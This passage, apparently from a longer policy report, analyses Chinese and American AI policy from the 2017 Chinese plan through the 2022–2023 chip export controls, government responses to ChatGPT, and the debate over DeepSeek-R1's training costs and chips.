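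Colvin and colleagues, at the Institute for Defense Analyses, used a stricter definition of AI research and found only $138 million in Chinese civilian spending that they could compare with American spending. They called this a lower bound and concluded that nobody could credibly estimate the total from public data. Neither team counted government guidance funds as research spending, because these are closer to state-backed venture capital. Colvin and colleagues thought such funds might have invested up to $6 billion in AI in 2018.

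It is still unclear which country spends more on military AI. MIT Technology Review noted that most of the AI money the United States planned for fiscal 2020 was for defence, so the United States might well be outspending China in that area. But the South China Morning Post reported that a later CSET study, based on thousands of Chinese military contracts, found that the Chinese military could be spending as much on AI as the American military, or more. Americans were right about China's ambition and may have been right about its military effort, but claims that the state was putting tens of billions a year into AI research were almost certainly wrong.

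### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress had meanwhile created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) to advise it, through the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2019, which became law in August 2018 (NSCAI, *Preface*). Schmidt chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. The other thirteen members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which sell computing services to the government.

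The commission published its final report in March 2021, more than a year after the lower spending estimates appeared. It took China's 2030 goal at face value. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work warned that China could surpass the United States within a decade and that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." They called $40 billion for federal AI research "a modest down payment" and expected hundreds of billions in federal spending to follow.

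NSCAI's *Final Report* made more specific proposals. It called for the government to double civilian AI research funding every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, about twenty times the 2021 budget. It also called for keeping the country at least two generations ahead of China in chips and coordinating export controls on chipmaking equipment with allies. The commissioners rejected the comparison with the race to the Moon, but asked Congress for a "National Defense Education Act II", named after the law that followed Sputnik. Klein reported their view that the United States and China could compete without ending joint research or all trade in technology.

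The commission proposed that the Pentagon spend $8 billion a year on AI research and development by 2025. Marine Corps Times (2021) put existing spending at about $1.5 billion, but other counts for the same period differ widely. Stanford HAI reports that a search for AI keywords in the fiscal 2021 budget request gave a total of $5.0 billion, while the Pentagon's accounting gave $841 million. Much of the gap depends on whether a count includes the full cost of a drone that uses AI or only the cost of its software. Analysts had faced the same difficulty with Chinese budgets.

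The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer. These figures appear to use the Pentagon's narrower measure. The 2024 request was less than a quarter of what the commission wanted for 2025.

### Subsidies for chip factories

President Joe Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act on 9 August 2022. It provided $52.7 billion for the semiconductor industry, including $39 billion to help companies build and expand factories in the United States. It also created a 25% tax credit for investment in chipmaking. Companies that took the subsidies had to agree not to expand advanced chip production in China for ten years.

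The act followed the commission's request for about $35 billion for chip factories, but the report may not have been what prompted it. Congress had already authorised such subsidies in January 2021, two months before the final report appeared, though it had not funded them. There were also good reasons for the act apart from AI. Schmidt and Work noted that a single plant, separated from China by 110 miles of water, made the vast majority of the most advanced chips. They also cited a shortage that had cost one American carmaker an estimated $2.5 billion. The risk of an invasion of Taiwan or another shortage would have worried Congress even if China had never published an AI plan.

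### The chip export controls

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued new export controls on chips. Earlier American restrictions had mostly applied to particular Chinese companies. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) call the new rules a decisive shift because they directly targeted the computing power behind advanced AI.

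Companies now needed a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and officials would normally refuse it. Wilse-Samson's *High Technology Competition* explains that the rules also covered chipmaking equipment, support from American personnel, and foreign products made with American technology. The provision on foreign products mattered because Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan. The equipment rules applied to Chinese plants making advanced memory chips or processors at 14 or 16 nanometres or below.

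The controls covered a chip only if it reached two thresholds. The first was a processing power score of 4,800, which officials calculated by multiplying the number of operations the chip could perform per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scored 4,992. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. This speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another.

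Nvidia responded by designing chips that met only one of the thresholds. The A800 and, in 2023, the H800 kept nearly all the AI processing power of the A100 and H100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second, below the other threshold. Nvidia could therefore sell both in China without a licence, and the Chinese company DeepSeek later trained its best-known models on the H800.

The bureau closed this gap on 17 October 2023 by dropping the data-exchange test. Any AI chip for data centres with a processing score of 4,800 or more now needed a licence. The bureau also added a test of performance density, the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, because buyers could otherwise have assembled the same computing power from a larger number of small chips. A smaller chip with a score of at least 1,600 fell under the controls if its density was 5.92 or more.

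| Nvidia chip | Processing score (approximate) | Data exchange (gigabytes per second) | October 2022 rules | October 2023 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 600 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A800 | 5,000 | 400 | Free to sell | Licence needed |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | Free to sell | Licence needed |

### Did the Plan cause the American response?

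The Plan is a better explanation for the first chip controls than ChatGPT, which OpenAI did not release until 30 November 2022, almost eight weeks after the controls appeared. When the bureau announced the controls, Thea Rozman Kendler, an assistant secretary of commerce, cited China's aim of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030 as a reason, along with its surveillance of its own citizens and its military modernisation. However, China had set that aim five years earlier.

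The mistaken spending estimates probably mattered less. Transformer, citing WIRED, traces the key work on the controls to a few people with ties to CSET and the White House science office, including Jason Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan. Matheny was CSET's first director and already a member of the NSCAI when CSET published the lower estimate, so he, at least, had every reason to know that China was not spending tens of billions a year. His concern evidently had other grounds. According to Transformer, one was the belief that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, would gain a lasting advantage.

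The administration's aims had also grown since the commission's report. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies was no longer enough, and that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible. This goal would have justified controls even if China had spent very little.

Other parts of the response would probably have happened without the Plan. The Pentagon started Project Maven, its best-known AI programme, in April 2017, three months before China published the Plan. The United States would probably also have had a national AI strategy by about 2019, since such strategies were spreading quickly even among governments that were not competing with China for first place. Canada published the first in 2017, and more than 30 other countries and regions had followed by December 2020, according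 to Stanford HAI. France promised €1.5 billion up to 2022 and Germany €3 billion up to 2025, while the entries for the Chinese and American strategies list no funding.

In October 2022, the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips. Few other governments had both a reason to hold China back and enough influence over the chip supply chain to try. The 2017 Plan gave American officials a date and a stated ambition to cite, but the controls also drew on a wider effort to restrict Chinese technology. Chinese companies had been unable to buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, since 2019. The Plan had itself listed the lack of high-end chips as a weakness, and after October 2022 the United States was deliberately exploiting it.

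## ChatGPT and the government response of 2023

The American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT free of charge on 30 November 2022. Almost anyone with an internet connection could try it, whereas in 2016 the public could only watch AlphaGo play. Over the year after the release, the United States and China adopted rules for the kind of model behind ChatGPT, the European Union agreed on rules of its own, the United Kingdom set up an institute to test such models, and several governments started paying for their own models. The launch made AI a subject for heads of government, but they disagreed about whether the chatbot was a warning of danger or a sign that they were falling behind. Most governments adapted existing laws, agencies and spending plans.

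### Why a chatbot moved governments when GPT-3 had not

OpenAI had produced arguably stronger evidence of progress in 2020. Its language model GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), over 100 times as many as its predecessor. It could translate, answer questions and write passable articles without separate training for each task. But people at first needed OpenAI's approval to use it and reached it through a programming interface, so most early users were developers and researchers. For ChatGPT, OpenAI took an improved version of GPT-3 and used human ratings to train it to follow instructions and hold a conversation. This was a smaller technical advance than GPT-3, but it reached far more people, with 100 million monthly users within two months by one widely quoted estimate.

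On 25 January 2023, Representative Jake Auchincloss gave a speech in the US House that ChatGPT had written, about a bill to create an AI centre with Israel. He asked for 100 words and had to refine the request several times, according to his office's *ChatGPT goes to Washington* (2023). The next day, Representative Ted Lieu introduced a resolution on AI that ChatGPT had written from a two-sentence prompt, according to Lieu's office's *Rep Lieu Introduces First Federal Legislation Ever Written by Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Lieu had called for regulation in the New York Times that week.

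Australian Labor MP Julian Hill used a partly machine-written speech to warn that AI could cause "mass destruction" and to call for an inquiry or a white paper, as NDTV's *Australian Lawmaker Says AI Could Cause "Mass Destruction"* reports. The Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, also gave a partly machine-written speech in parliament and called ChatGPT's abilities "both fascinating and terrifying", according to SBS's *Danish PM says AI is 'terrifying and fascinating'*.

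In these stunts, politicians tested the technology on their own work, which few of them could have done with GPT-3. There is no evidence here that ChatGPT changed anyone's vote. The politicians also drew different lessons from it. Hill praised AI's potential for health care and transport in the same speech that warned of destruction.

Even specialists seem to react differently to a product than to research. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reflects on 43 sessions of a tabletop game in which players act as governments and AI companies. The three lead facilitators had been rehearsing rapid AI progress since 2020, yet they admit that their gut reactions were unprepared when so much of it arrived in a product with little warning. In the games, government policy was usually slow and reactive, with states catching up on the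 last generation of AI. This evidence comes from recollections of a simulation, but it agrees with what happened after November 2022.

### How much attention rose

Legislators mentioned AI less often in 2022 than in 2021, then more often in 2023, after ChatGPT's launch. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) counted 1,547 mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 81 countries in 2021 and 1,340 in 2022. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), which covered 80 countries and revised the 2022 figure to 1,247, counted 2,175 mentions in 2023, a rise of 74%.

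Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) continues the series but now counts each legislative session only once, however often speakers mention AI in it. The latest edition, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), drops the count of mentions and reports how many witnesses appeared at congressional hearings on AI. The table lists the editions separately where their methods or figures differ.

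| Measure | Edition | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of AI in legislatures | 2023 | 1,547 | 1,340 | | | |
| Mentions of AI in legislatures | 2024 | | 1,247 | 2,175 | | |
| Mentions of AI in legislatures (by session) | 2025 | | | 1,557 | 1,889 | |
| AI bills proposed in the US Congress | 2023 and 2024 | 134 | 88 | 181 | | |
| AI bills proposed in the US Congress | 2025 | | | 171 | 221 | |
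| AI-related laws passed worldwide | 2024 | | 39 | 28 | | |
| AI-related laws passed worldwide | 2025 | | | 30 | 40 | |
| Witnesses at congressional AI hearings | 2026 | | 18 | 131 | | 102 |
| US federal regulations mentioning AI | 2024 to 2026 | | 16 | 25 | 59 | 58 |

ChatGPT's worldwide launch did not have the same effect on every legislature. Mentions of AI in the British parliament rose from 146 in 2022 to 405 in 2023, the highest count of any country that year, while those in the United States rose from 138 to 240. Spain led in 2022 with 273, but its count must have fallen in 2023, when Australia was third with 227.

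The doubling of bills in the US Congress probably exaggerates the effect of ChatGPT. Both 2021 and 2023 were the first years of two-year Congresses, when members tend to introduce more bills, so 2021 is a better baseline than 2022. The increase from 2021 to 2023 was 35%. But the number rose again in 2024, the second year of a Congress, whereas it had fallen in 2022. The jump in witnesses, from 18 to 131, is much too large for the congressional calendar to explain.

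In 2023, legislators talked about AI far more than they legislated on it. The number of AI-related laws passed worldwide fell to 28, and Stanford HAI rated only two of them as mainly about AI. The US Congress passed one of its 181 AI-related bills. These counts exclude executive orders and ministry regulations, which were how the United States and China acted that year.

### Safety and regulation

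The American government's response began with voluntary pledges from companies. On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the White House that they would test their systems before release, partly with outside experts; share information about risks; let the public report problems; and disclose when content was AI-generated.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October, required any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to tell the government about the training, its security measures and the results of its safety tests. By outside estimates, no existing model had reached that threshold. Biden based the requirement on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law for mobilising industry. He also told agencies to prepare guidance on labelling AI-generated content, protecting privacy and civil rights,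 and helping affected workers. One weakness of the order was that any later president could cancel it with a signature.

In April 2023 the British government announced a £100 million taskforce to build national AI capabilities and make AI safe. By the autumn it had been renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, was focusing on the risks of the most advanced models, and had agreements with leading companies for early access to them. On 1 and 2 November the government held the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, where twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration acknowledging that AI could cause catastrophic harm. The United Kingdom also turned the taskforce into an AI Safety Institute, which Stanford HAI describes as the first government-backed body of its kind.

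The G7, a group of seven large democratic economies, started the Hiroshima process on generative AI at its summit in Japan in May. On 30 October, the day Biden signed his order, its leaders published eleven guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Companies that followed the code would assess risks before and after release, protect their systems from theft and report on the systems' limits. The code had no enforcement mechanism, and much of it resembled the promises the American companies had already made.

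The European Union was the only one of these to write binding law for the models themselves. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021, with duties that depended mainly on how people used a system. A program that screened job applicants, for example, would face strict rules, while one that filtered spam would face almost none. This approach suited general-purpose models badly, because the company that trains one cannot know all the ways its customers will use it. Negotiators therefore added separate rules for these models in the deal of 9 December 2023.

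Under the final act, every provider of a general-purpose model has to document how it works, give information to companies that build on it, respect EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, also have to evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The threshold is a tenth of the American one and, by most estimates, low enough to cover GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

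### Catching up

Other measures aimed to give countries more computing power or models of their own. Britain, which hosted the safety summit, was among the first to take such measures. According to Stanford HAI, its government promised £800 million in 2023 for a supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh and £500 million for the AI Research Resource, a pool of computing power for researchers. These measures overlapped with the safety effort, since officials wanted to use Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, for safety research.

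France put more emphasis on building companies. President Emmanuel Macron announced €500 million in June 2023 to create AI "champions", and the state investment bank joined the first funding round of Mistral, a Paris start-up that trains language models. In the Gulf, a government-funded institute in Abu Dhabi released the open-weight model Falcon in May 2023. In March 2024 Abu Dhabi set up MGX, a state-owned AI investment company that aimed to manage $100 billion, and that November Saudi Arabia announced a $100 billion AI initiative that included Arabic-language models. Both figures are investment goals with no specified time frame, so, like the Chinese targets of 2017, they give little indication of yearly state spending.

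Japan and India moved more slowly. In February 2024 Japan's industry ministry started a programme to subsidise computing power for domestic developers of large models. In March India launched the $1.25 billion IndiaAI Mission to provide at least 10,000 AI chips through partnerships with companies and to support Indian models and start-ups. The same month the Indian government dropped a demand that companies seek official approval before releasing new AI models. It had made the demand less than a month earlier, and entrepreneurs and investors had objected.

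### China's response

China tried both to catch up and to tighten control. On 11 April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI. On 28 April the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for the country to attach importance to developing artificial general intelligence, foster an environment for innovation and guard against the risks. The Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI", so the leaders may not have adopted the American companies' goal of matching human abilities. They made the statement at a regular meeting on the economy, which suggests that they saw AI largely as a source of growth.

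Companies could hardly have obeyed the draft rules. According to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), developers would have had to guarantee the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of all their training data and outputs. No one can guarantee this for a model trained on a large part of the internet, and chatbots regularly make things up. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published proposals for softer wording. Technology companies lobbied quietly, especially Baidu, which had released an invitation-only chatbot, Ernie Bot, a month before the draft appeared.

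The final measures, published in July and in force from 15 August, reflected many of these proposals. Developers no longer had to "ensure" the qualities of their training data, only to "employ effective measures" to improve them. The measures covered only services offered to the public in China, which left companies freer to do research and build internal tools, and they encouraged the development of generative AI. But the political limits remained. Services had to uphold "core socialist values", and providers whose products could influence public opinion had to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms.

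Singer and Sheehan attribute the softening to a pattern in Chinese policy, in which the party loosens its rules when it feels technologically weak and tightens them when it feels strong. The regulator was strictest between 2020 and 2022, when Chinese companies dominated the facial recognition market. ChatGPT showed that those companies had fallen behind in language models, and the October 2022 chip controls threatened to keep them behind. But the economy was also in trouble. Growth in 2022 was among the lowest in decades, youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023, and people had protested against the pandemic lockdowns.

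The explanation is plausible, but 2023 is a poor test of it. By Singer and Sheehan's own account, technological confidence and the economy moved in the same direction from 2017 until 2025, so either could have led officials to relax the rules. The order of events also counts against the idea that shock at ChatGPT alone led them to do so. The regulator wrote its strict draft after ChatGPT appeared and relaxed it only after companies and experts complained.

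In China, officials, investors and researchers spent much of early 2023 debating why an American company had built ChatGPT first. Some blamed censorship, and others blamed a shortage of good Chinese-language data, advanced chips or investors willing to fund research without an obvious product. Singer and Sheehan's history supports another explanation, that the government had been backing a different kind of AI. After 2017 its leaders saw AI mainly as a set of separate applications, such as surveillance cameras, speech recognition and factory automation, and Chinese companies did very well at these.

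A lecture to China's top legislators shows how reasonable this seemed at the time. In 2018 the computer scientist Tieniu Tan, a senior official of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told them, correctly at the time, that AI's recent breakthroughs were all in specialised systems and that general AI was still in its starting phase (Tan (2018), in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*). He also urged support for basic research and more tolerance of failure, which critics asked for again five years later. The chip controls explain little here, because OpenAI had trained the model behind ChatGPT before they came into force.

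### Which measures ChatGPT caused

Much of what governments did in 2023 began before ChatGPT. The table separates the earlier work from what they added.

| Measure | Work before 30 November 2022 | What governments added afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A full proposal from 2021, and draft clauses on general-purpose AI from member states in 2022 | Detailed duties for general-purpose models, with a computing threshold |
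| China's generative AI measures | Rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and a register of algorithms | Rules for public chatbots and other generators |
| US Executive Order 14110 | A White House "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" and work on voluntary risk standards | Compulsory reports on very large models |
| UK computing investment | An official review of the country's computing needs, begun in 2022 | Promises of £1.3 billion |
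| Falcon (Abu Dhabi) | Research on an earlier Arabic language model | An open-weight release that attracted worldwide attention |
| UK AI Safety Institute and Bletchley summit | No comparable institute or summit | Both |

The Bletchley summit and the British institute have the best claim to be new. The EU's rules for general-purpose AI are partly new. Member states had put the subject into their negotiating text before ChatGPT could have influenced it, but they had postponed the details. The launch made those details urgent, and the European Parliament added its own requirements for such models to its June 2023 position. Without ChatGPT, the EU would still have had an AI Act, but probably with weaker or vaguer rules for these models.

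China's measures also drew heavily on earlier work. The regulator's deepfake rules, which already required labels on synthetic content, took effect on 10 January 2023, too soon for ChatGPT to have prompted them. Officials then adapted the register they had created for recommendation algorithms, as Singer and Sheehan note. Falcon is an even clearer example of work that began before ChatGPT's release. Its developers started training the 40-billion-parameter version in December 2022, and a project of that size takes more than a few weeks to plan.

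Politicians' statements about ChatGPT are good evidence that it got their attention, but weaker evidence that it led to particular measures. Stanford HAI's view that the rise in congressional bills "likely reflects" awareness of technologies such as ChatGPT is reasonable, but it is inferred from timing. By the autumn there were also other influences. OpenAI had released the much stronger GPT-4, thousands of people had signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems, and in May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The Bletchley summit responded to these warnings at least as much as to ChatGPT.

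Many governments reacted to ChatGPT, which suggests that its launch mattered. But they reacted so differently that the launch cannot explain the content of their policies.

### Danger or falling behind

Governments seem to have responded somewhat differently depending on whether they had leading AI companies of their own. The United States did, so its officials had little reason to fear that they were behind and could treat ChatGPT mainly as a safety problem. They also had a separate policy for the contest with China. In July, four days after the companies made their safety pledges, the Senate voted for a bill to track American investment in Chinese technology. The Commerce Department tightened the chip controls two weeks before Biden signed his order. France, the Gulf states, Japan and India had more catching up to do and put more of their effort into it.

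This does not explain the EU, which had no company to match OpenAI and still chose regulation. Its negotiators were already working on a bill, and adding rules to it was far easier than starting an industry. China had a powerful regulator with a register of algorithms, and the United Kingdom had a new taskforce whose leaders were worried about extreme risks. In each case, the institution that was ready to act strongly influenced which lesson the government drew from ChatGPT. This is another example of Kingdon's policy window, although the pattern is only suggestive with so few governments.

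Some governments also changed their minds when regulation threatened their own companies. In November 2023 France, by then the home of Mistral, joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for general-purpose models and proposed codes of conduct instead. The final EU AI Act kept binding rules but lightened the duties for some open-weight models. India retreated from requiring official approval after similar complaints from businesses. In both cases businesses had told officials that regulation would leave the country behind, and officials had learned nothing new that was reassuring about the technology.

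### What lasted

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended its framework for reports on large models. In a new order three days later, he made American dominance in AI the goal, told agencies to drop measures that stood in its way, and asked for an action plan within 180 days. The Republican platform had promised in July 2024 to cancel Executive Order 14110, so the revocation cannot have been a response to DeepSeek's R1 model, which was released the same day.

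After the revocation, the federal government kept issuing AI-related regulations at about the same rate. Stanford HAI counts 58 in 2025 and 59 in 2024, but the 2025 total includes orders that loosened rules. States passed 150 AI-related laws in 2025, up from 49 in 2023. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considered too burdensome.

The summits also shifted away from safety. At the second, in Seoul in May 2024, leaders set innovation and inclusion as goals alongside safety, though ten governments and the EU agreed to connect their safety institutes. The third, the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, went further. Sixty countries signed a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. Vice President JD Vance told the meeting he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety,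 and European leaders announced large investments there. Later that week the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

Like the American order, some of the spending did not last. In August 2024 Britain's new Labour government withdrew the £1.3 billion, saying the previous Conservative government had never properly funded it. Labour kept Isambard-AI, and in June 2025 promised up to £750 million for the Edinburgh supercomputer after all.

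Rules with a firmer legal basis lasted longer. The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, three weeks after the Commission published a voluntary code to help companies comply. China's generative AI measures also stayed in force, and chatbot providers there continued to register with the regulator.

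## DeepSeek-R1 and the argument over chip export controls

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, released R1, an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and coding. The United States had spent more than two years trying to limit China's access to the chips that such models need, so R1 became evidence in the argument over whether export controls worked. Some analysts thought the controls had failed or even backfired, while others thought they had not yet had time to take effect.

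During 2025 the US government restricted the strongest Nvidia chip still on legal sale in China, allowed it again, and then agreed to let China buy a much stronger one. R1 probably contributed to the restriction, but it explains little of what followed.

### What R1 showed

R1 is a reasoning model, meaning that it writes out a long series of intermediate steps before answering, in which it can check its work and try a different approach. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model in September 2024. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a general language model it had released that December. Both models have 671 billion parameters but use only 37 billion for each token (a word or part of a word), because they send each token to a few of their many specialised parts. This greatly reduces the computing power needed to train and run them.

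The scores below come from DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The paper uses OpenAI's reported scores for o1 because o1 was hard to access from mainland China.

| Test | What it measures | R1 | o1 | V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics (% correct) | 79.8 | 79.2 | 39.2 |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics (% correct) | 97.3 | 96.4 | 90.2 |
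| Codeforces | Programming contests (rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 | 1,134 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software (% solved) | 49.2 | 48.9 | 42.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science (% correct) | 71.5 | 75.7 | 59.1 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions (% correct) | 30.1 | 47.0 | 24.9 |

R1 was about level with o1 in mathematics and programming, but weaker in science and much weaker in factual recall. The R1 paper's comparison includes several tests that R1 lost, although the chip analysts Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) complained in *DeepSeek Debates* that DeepSeek had left out tests on which R1 did not lead. Their point about timing was better, since OpenAI had already shown much stronger results for o1's successor, o3, and a month before R1 Google had released a cheaper reasoning model that did about as well. R1 was evidence that a Chinese company could catch up with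 a new American method within months, but DeepSeek had not taken the lead.

The training method was fairly simple. DeepSeek gave V3 questions whose answers a computer could check, had it write 16 answers to each, and rewarded the correct ones. Each answer's score was its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0 (leaving aside a separate reward for formatting), each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The training then makes answers like the right ones more likely. An early version called R1-Zero, trained with this method alone and no human examples of reasoning, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME. A common alternative trains a second model, often as large as the first, to judge the answers, which takes much more memory and computing power.

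R1's price was more unusual than its scores. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1-preview, about 27 times as much. These figures come from *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, by the Bank of Italy economist Taboga (2026). Patel and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek was selling at cost to win customers. But DeepSeek had published the weights under a permissive licence, so any company with enough chips could offer R1 and compete on price.

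The alarm over DeepSeek's R1 did not come until 27 January, a week after the model's release, when Nvidia's shares fell 17%. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei called DeepSeek's V3 the real innovation and R1 essentially a copy of OpenAI's approach. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek, but he still gave V3 credit. He suspected that R1 got so much attention partly because it showed users its reasoning, which OpenAI's o1 did not. As with GPT-3 and ChatGPT, the more important technical advance came first, and few people outside the field noticed it.

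### What the cost figures cover

DeepSeek's final training run for V3 cost about $6 million, which many people mistook for the cost of training R1. DeepSeek had published the figure a month before R1, in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It calculated this by multiplying the hours its Nvidia H800 chips had run by an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip, and it later did the same for R1.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
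|---|---|---|
| V3: training on 14.8 trillion tokens of text | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: training on longer documents | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: final adjustments | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating example answers for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

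DeepSeek's reported GPU hours for training V3 are plausible. On the company's cluster of 2,048 H800s, the longest stage would have taken about 54 days, and the company reports that it took less than two months.

The V3 figure explicitly excludes earlier research and trial runs, and it also omits salaries and the chips DeepSeek used for other work. A company that trains a model for $6 million has usually spent many times that amount learning how to do it. Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, had access to about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H800 and H20. They put total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion. These are outside estimates, and Amodei repeated the chip count but warned that nobody could be certain of it.

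DeepSeek first disclosed the $294,000 cost of training R1 in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* describes it as the company's first estimate for R1. Some headlines treated it as the whole cost, but Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* correctly adds it to the roughly $6 million for the base model. Before rounding, the total is $5.87 million. Patel and colleagues had suspected in January that DeepSeek was keeping quiet about R1's computing needs to hide how many chips it had. The later figure doesn't settle whether they were right, because it omits DeepSeek's preparatory experiments on a smaller model.

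V3 was cheap even on a like-for-like basis. Taboga cites Stanford estimates of $79 million in computing costs for GPT-4 and $170 million for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. But the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly, and Amodei argued that V3 was roughly on trend. He guessed that costs fell about fourfold a year and that V3 was about as good as American models from a year earlier would have been with half the computing power. By those guesses, V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as those models, or $5 million if they had cost $40 million.

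Both of Amodei's numbers are guesses, and the result depends heavily on them. In defending the controls, the Foundation for American Innovation used another estimate, that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling computing power every 5 to 14 months. At the slow end of that range, costs fall by less than half in a year, so V3 should have been only 3.6 times cheaper and would look like a surprise. Still, V3 was probably a good result within a known trend, and was new in that a Chinese company had achieved it first.

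### Which chips DeepSeek used

| Nvidia chip | Legal to sell to China without a licence | DeepSeek's use |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | Until August 2022 | Early experiments for R1 |
| H800 | Until October 2023 | Training V3 and R1 |
| H20 | Until April 2025 | Part of its reported stock, with more on order |
| H100 | Never, in practice | Reported but unconfirmed |

High-Flyer had bought 10,000 A100s legally in 2021. The US government first required a licence for them in August 2022, in a notice sent to Nvidia six weeks before the general rules. The H800s were legal too. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*, Nvidia confirmed that DeepSeek received them before the restrictions took effect. US officials suspected the company of also having unauthorised H100s, and Patel and colleagues thought it had access to about 10,000 of them. Amodei reasoned that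 any H100s in China must have been smuggled, but Nvidia said that DeepSeek's work fully complied with the controls.

DeepSeek's engineers put much of their effort into compensating for the H800's slower exchange of data with other chips. They scheduled the work so that chips kept calculating while data was in transit, which avoided nearly all of the delay. They also stored many numbers in 8 bits, which saved memory and sped up the calculations. American laboratories had been using 8-bit training for some time, so the export controls were not the only reason to do it. But the work on data exchange was at least partly a response to the limits of the chips still available under the controls.

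### Had the controls failed?

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published nine days after R1, argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress by forcing engineers there to find methods that used less computing power. American companies could buy as much as they liked and had little reason to economise. Once China could make its own advanced chips, which Brookings considered inevitable, it would have both the chips and the better methods. The paper recommended that the United States try to stay ahead through investment and light regulation instead of trying to hold China back.

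In CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, Yasir Atalan argued that the controls could not stop innovation but would limit how widely Chinese companies could offer their models, since serving millions of users also takes many chips. He wanted narrower controls with better enforcement. He did not yet consider R1 a Sputnik moment, partly because it depended on American hardware, whereas the Soviets had needed little from the United States. He also suggested that the Chinese government had probably orchestrated the release of R1 and three other models before the Lunar New Year, but gave no evidence.

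Other analysts argued that the controls had not had time to work. Huw Roberts pointed out in his RUSI commentary that DeepSeek had obtained its H800s before the October 2023 ban, so its models were a poor test of the stricter rules. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) added that Nvidia had only just begun delivering Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, and argued that the gap would grow as American companies installed the new chips and Chinese stockpiles aged. Both cited DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had told an interviewer that money was not an obstacle but "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

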